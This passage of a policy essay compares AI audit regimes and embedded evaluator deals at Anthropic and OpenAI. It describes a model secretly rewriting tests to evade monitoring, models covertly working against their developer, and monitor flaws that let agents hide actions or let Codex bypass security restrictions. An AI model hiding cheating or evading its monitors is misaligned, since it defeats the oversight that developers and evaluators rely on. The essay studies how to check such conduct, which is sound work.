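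Some parts of an AI audit do resemble a meter reading, however, and back-checks could start with those. A second team can check whether the monitor was running in 50 randomly chosen sessions, whether the developer finished a required test before a release, or whether the logs contain a break-in that the first auditor did not report.

Random assignment needs a reasonable number of auditors, but only a few organisations can examine a frontier model in depth. Some, such as METR and Apollo Research, already have agreements with developers. If a regulator excludes everyone with a conflict of interest, only one or two auditors may remain. Assigning auditors could still help, because it would stop developers from rewarding a lenient one with repeat business. Guaranteed income from a central pool might also attract new firms.

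Back-checks would also be riskier for AI than for chimneys in Gujarat, because a second team testing a dangerous model could have an accident like the one at the UK AI Security Institute. And the regulator in Gujarat could look for patterns across hundreds of factories, but there are so few frontier developers that a dishonest auditor might go unnoticed for years.

These differences don't reduce the conflict of interest. AI auditors may face a stronger one than auditors in Gujarat did, because a frontier developer can offer much more money and a vague standard makes it easier to give the client the benefit of the doubt.

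### The laws compared with the experiment

| | Gujarat's new system | California | Illinois | FRONTIER Act, for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is an audit compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes, if the bill passes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The researchers, at random | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed verifiers |
| Who pays? | A central pool | The developer | The developer | Presumably the developer |
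| Does anyone repeat the work? | Yes, for a random sample | Only if someone investigates a complaint | No | Officials may order it |
| Who gets the full report? | The regulator | The developer | The developer | The government, on request, and the developer |

California and Illinois forbid developers to make an auditor's pay depend on her findings, and the federal bill does the same for annual audits. These rules address the crudest conflict of interest, but they aren't enough. In Gujarat, auditors had a reason to write clean reports even without a bonus, because a plant that disliked an honest report could hire someone else the following year.

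The federal bill comes closest to the Gujarat experiment, although the developer still picks its own verifier. It lets officials order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Without any change to the bill, officials could pick a few findings at random every six months and have a different licensed verifier check them, much like Gujarat's back-checks. If they ordered new assessments only after an accident, verifiers would have little reason to expect a check in a normal year.

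California could also strengthen its rules on auditor independence without passing a new law. AB 1405 requires registered auditors to follow any additional independence standards the agency adopts. The agency could use this to bring back the 12-month wait before an auditor joins a former client, or possibly to limit how many years in a row a firm may audit the same developer. These standards would have a limited effect as long as developers can choose not to be audited.

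Illinois has the opposite problem, because its audit is compulsory but the law has developers hire their own auditors. To copy Gujarat, the legislature would have to amend the law so that each large developer paid into a common fund and the state assigned the auditors. It has until January 2028, when the first audits are due, to do this before developers and auditors form long relationships. It could start with back-checks, which would work even if developers still chose their auditors, and it could let the attorney general see the full reports.

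## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Illinois won't require its first audits until 2028, and Congress may never pass the federal bill. In the meantime, Anthropic and OpenAI have both invited embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal systems and staff. No law sets the terms, so each company negotiated its own. The evaluators will see far more than a tester who gets only a finished model, but the company chooses them and can remove some of what they want to publish.

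### What tests of a finished model miss

Suppose a model being trained to write software starts rewriting the tests it is supposed to pass. The engineers notice and penalise it, and the rewriting disappears from their records. The model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned to cheat only in ways the developer's monitoring misses. An outside tester who gets the finished model for two weeks could easily see good behaviour in either case. An evaluator with access to checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) could compare its behaviour before and after the penalty, and search the training records for cheating that the monitoring missed.

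Tests before a public release also come too late for harm that a model does during internal use, as at Hugging Face.

Outside evaluators can get some of this evidence without working inside the company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR was given access by four companies to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and was told how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved what non-public information it could disclose in the public version. But an outside evaluator has to know what to ask for. One who works in the company's offices might hear that a team switched off its monitor last week, and then ask to see the logs.

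### Two promises in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access", and he committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its competitors did (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them.

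Amodei called this the key step toward verifying any promise to slow down. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to postpone their largest training runs, each would want proof that the other had done so, but neither would let the other's engineers in to check. An outside team working at both companies could provide the proof without passing either company's secrets to the other.

Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Under these, a company should get time to address assessors' findings before they are published. Software researchers commonly give a manufacturer about 90 days to fix a flaw, and such a delay makes sense when somebody could exploit it. There is less reason to delay a finding that a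 company has misled the public, because publishing it sooner doesn't help attackers.

### The dispute over publication

Reuters reported in mid-October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The companies feared that the findings would leak trade secrets. In a later Reuters story published by CNA, *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open in them.

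Another source told Reuters that such disputes are hard to settle because the information an evaluator needs to explain a risk may also be what a company regards as important intellectual property. For instance, a developer might have a new training method that rewards a model for finishing tasks quickly. A rival would like to copy the method, but readers may need to know about it to understand why the model takes dangerous shortcuts.

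On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day, on terms that largely met these requests. METR was in a good position to bargain because few organisations can do this work and Amodei had already named METR in his essay.

### METR at Anthropic

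Six METR employees now have Anthropic computers, office space and access to internal tools, roughly matching what the company's own risk assessors have. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues the wrong goals, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR had much less access in its earlier reviews of the company's risk reports. For one of those, it relied on internal documents that Anthropic selected, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees.

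Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture, or internal design, remain off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries about leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. This might apply if a new design let a model do most of its reasoning in numbers that nobody can read. Monitors that read the model's written reasoning would then miss much of it, and METR would need to know about the design to explain why.

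METR also keeps the six apart from its other staff. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

The team can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic does have a contractual right to redact information from the report, but only in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. For example, if Anthropic removed an embarrassing paragraph and called it a trade secret, METR could tell readers that it disagreed.

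Only METR has these terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report on this basis.
- The second tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may challenge publicly.
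- The third tier adds employee-like access.

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Starting new evaluators on a small task is a sensible precaution. But Anthropic has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after the current review, which gives SecureBio a reason to be agreeable until then, though it may not act on that reason.

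### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations and gave each a different job:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company. It will test four claims: training didn't encourage such behaviour, strong tests don't provoke it, it hasn't happened during internal use, and the models' reasoning would reveal it.
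- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of how well the monitors work.
- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating in its models. It will also get access to a handful of models.
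- Goodfire, which makes tools for studying what happens inside a model, will monitor training runs and help to correct unwanted behaviour.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choices but thinks Goodfire's job looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. Its work may well make the models safer, but it is less useful as a check on the company because Goodfire will help fix the training runs it examines.

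Apollo's first-stage access is fairly deep, covering selected unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, behaviour the monitors flagged, and records of how OpenAI intervened in training. Within its chosen run, METR can set its own priorities and design experiments. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October.

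Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI approves each member of Transluce's team and decides on every request for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation.

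OpenAI's protocols also call for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A cooling-off period typically stops an evaluator from immediately joining the company she has examined. It can also protect secrets if it stops her from joining a rival, a concern for AI companies according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But only a few employers need these skills, so a two-year ban on working for most of them could deter good people from becoming evaluators.

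### From a conversation to a published finding

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI tells an Apollo evaluator over coffee that her team switched off a monitor for three days because it slowed down training. If she isn't on a list of approved staff, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before discussing the substance with her. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but not without the company knowing who those people are.

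Apollo also can't publish what the engineer said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the monitoring logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents evaluators from publishing hearsay as fact, but it could also leave readers knowing only that OpenAI declined to confirm something about its monitoring.

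At Anthropic, the engineer could have told METR about the finding as she would tell a colleague. METR could then have published it unless the details fell into an agreed category for redaction.

OpenAI's redaction right is broader than Anthropic's in at least one case. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information", which covers almost everything an embedded evaluator learns. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may not demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce and Apollo can both tell readers when redactions have weakened the evidence for their conclusions.

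Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found that such a model deceived its supervisors, the public would not learn this from its report. But the OpenAI Foundation's committee, which has the power to stop a release, will get the unredacted version.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
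|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the evaluator? | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose all four, and it approves each member of Transluce's team |
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee for risk assessments but uses free access to developers' models | METR and Transluce take no fee, and OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| What may it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, privileged information and architecture | Selected models, records and staff, which differ between assessors |
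| What may it publish? | Its assessments, without a veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly | Reports with OpenAI's redactions. Apollo needs an attestation or its own proof for what staff tell it, and Transluce can't report on internal-only models |
| What can it stop? | Nothing | Nothing, though a committee that can stop a release gets Transluce's full report |

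### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI, so its statement is better evidence than the same claim from a critic.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Those messages would be valuable because engineers may complain to one another that a test crashed halfway through, while the report to managers describes it as complete. Mother Jones objects to OpenAI's control over people and access, and to its calling the assessments "collaborations". The magazine discloses a conflict of interest, since its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but its account of the restrictions matches what the assessors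 published.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time and to share what it learns. There is some support for this in its plan with Transluce for a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader access, although the two haven't settled the details.

The lack of standards is a weaker excuse. Anthropic had announced its terms a month earlier, and OpenAI could have adopted most of them. METR had also published proposals. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has a standard for minimum operating conditions, which Transluce will use to describe the conditions it worked under.

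Mowshowitz is glad the assessments are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange them, but he concludes that they don't meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI instead presents them as fulfilling the White House Accord, which he finds plausible. The Accord contains nothing about employee-like access.

OpenAI's programme has one advantage over Anthropic's, because four organisations with different methods are less likely than a single team to overlook a problem. If METR's six people misunderstand how a monitor works, Anthropic has no second embedded team to correct them.

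### Three dismissed researchers

In October 2026, between Altman's promise and the announcement of the four assessors, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. The company said they had mishandled confidential information. Two of them linked their dismissal to their contact with outside evaluators. All three later said they were worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluation.

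One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the November announcement, he wrote that Altman's phrase about employee-like access was an "awkward overpromise".

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who helps evaluators has to handle confidential information, and the company sets rules for what he may share and how. He might break a rule by accident, or because he thinks the evaluators need a document his manager won't release. A company could also enforce its rules strictly against an employee whose help to evaluators had become inconvenient. Outsiders can't tell what happened here without seeing what the researchers shared, what permission they had, and how OpenAI has treated similar breaches.

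Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals expose the risks of self-policing. Koch helps whistleblowers at AI companies to speak out, so he is not neutral. His conclusion would be easy to defend if OpenAI had punished the researchers for helping evaluators, but it is harder to defend if they leaked secrets. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs will think carefully before telling an assessor about a broken monitor, especially if the assessor then has to tell OpenAI that she came forward.

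Anthropic's rule is easier for an employee to follow because she doesn't have to guess whether management would object. She can share what she would share with a colleague on the risk team unless it falls into a listed category.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers. A developer may not punish these employees, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The same protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 itself, for example by not following its published safety framework. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and keep anyone who uses it informed about how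 the company is responding.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who maintains the company's computers might not qualify even if she was the first to notice that an agent had escaped. The law's threshold for a catastrophic risk is also about as high as Illinois's, and many things an evaluator would want to hear about fall well below it.

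SB 53 also lists who may receive a protected report: the state attorney general, a federal authority, the employee's own superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR and Apollo aren't on the list. The law could protect a safety researcher who told the attorney general that a monitor didn't work, but the researcher couldn't rely on it if they told only an assessor working in the same office.

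The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is broader in most respects. It would protect contractors as well as employees in any job, and it would cover reports that a company failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no other law. An employee who won could get her job back and double her lost pay. But it too protects reports to government, Congress and people inside the company, so someone who spoke only to an embedded evaluator would probably have no protection. Legislators could fix this by adding evaluators to the list of recipients, at least when the developer has agreed to let them in.

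### Money, friends and the choice of assessor

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Developers including Anthropic and OpenAI do give it access to their models and tokens, the units in which they bill for model use, and Gyges points out that tokens are worth money.

METR could probably pay for much of this itself, since it announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It would still need the developers' permission to use unreleased models.

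Gyges also traces METR's funding to people connected with Anthropic. In his account, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from Anthropic investors. As Open Philanthropy, its former name, it funded the research centre from which METR later separated. It also funded a programme at the think tank RAND that gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

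These links show that METR and Anthropic belong to the same small community, but not that anybody directs METR's findings. Gyges suspects that Coefficient always meant the RAND money for METR, but concedes he can't prove it. He also says METR seems to have mostly cut its direct tie to Coefficient. Choosing Apollo Research instead wouldn't avoid the problem, because Apollo received start-up funding from Open Philanthropy in 2023.

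METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An evaluator may find it hard to write that a friend's team was careless. Gyges thinks METR would fail the independence rules that accountants follow, and suggests that it hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR could do this fairly cheaply, and if the review found no problems, that would answer much of his criticism.

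Commercial ties can be stronger still. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. An assessor that refuses such an offer may be independent-minded, but its owners would know how much the company they are examining might pay for it.

An assessor that does well for a company may also get more work there. Apollo Research's list of publications, *Scheming research*, shows that Apollo tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for deception and sabotage in July. The list also includes an article calling for outside assessments of training runs, the kind of work OpenAI has now given Apollo. Apollo may be right that the world needs such assessments, but it also benefits when developers agree.

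Developers also choose their assessors, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. A public body could choose the assessor from a short list, even if there are too few qualified teams to assign them at random. It could at least require a developer to explain publicly why it ended an evaluator's access.

Developers reasonably worry that outside evaluators could be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds secrets from several developers would be an attractive target for spies. That risk is a good reason to keep the work on the developer's premises and computers, but a much weaker reason to limit which employees the evaluator may talk to.

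### What an embedded review found at OpenAI

Neither agreement had led to a published assessment by early December, when Transluce was due to start its six weeks. In an earlier exercise, from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI to examine the system that monitors its agents. The researchers had deep access to code and documents and could talk to some of the technical staff.

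The Straits Times reports that the two researchers found several new weaknesses. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, bypass security restrictions and act with all of its user's permissions. The researchers examined the system as it was on or before 21 July, around the time of the Hugging Face attack.

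Two people found these flaws in three weeks at a company with far more staff and money, which is good evidence for embedded evaluation. It doesn't show that they found most of the flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw they found that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary in October. The terms of that exercise barred the evaluators from independently disclosing what OpenAI had redacted. Keeping the details of an unrepaired flaw secret is especially important here, because an AI agent that reads about a gap in its own monitoring might exploit it. Once OpenAI has repaired the flaw, it has much less reason to hide how serious the flaw was or how long it existed.

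### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to the supervision of big banks. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangers before they reach the public. Anthropic admits the parallel isn't perfect.

The difference is mostly legal. Resident examiners at a large American bank work for agencies such as the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury Department. These examiners can look into all the bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. Banks must pay fees for their supervision, and they can't dismiss an examiner. The agency can fine a bank, remove its executives, or order it to end an unsafe practice.

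If METR discovers that Anthropic has been hiding failed tests, it can publish the fact, but it can't compel testimony or order the company to stop training. Gyges points out that Anthropic could also end the arrangement, though it would get some bad publicity.

Size is another difference. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison is unfavorable to Anthropic, because "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". They could spend most of their time keeping up with internal reports. Krell is right that six people can't watch the whole company, but they can check particular claims. They will need to choose those claims carefully, and Anthropic would need to admit more evaluators as its models become more capable.

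Legal power and large teams don't guarantee success either. In 2012, about 110 examiners from two agencies were stationed at JPMorgan Chase when its traders lost around $6 billion on complicated bets, but none worked in the office that placed those bets.

Unlike bank examiners, METR has the right to publish its findings. Bank examination reports are confidential, so depositors usually learn of a problem only when the regulator issues a formal order or the bank fails. This secrecy prevents a critical report from starting a run on a sound bank. An AI developer has no depositors who might rush to withdraw their money, so there is less reason to hide an evaluator's conclusions from the public.

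A law for embedded AI evaluators could copy the banking rules on access, obstruction and compulsory fees, and keep METR's right to publish. It could also copy the rule that bars senior bank examiners, for a year after leaving the agency, from working for a bank they supervised. The evaluators would still need a regulator that could act on their findings and had staff who knew enough about AI to tell serious findings from minor ones.
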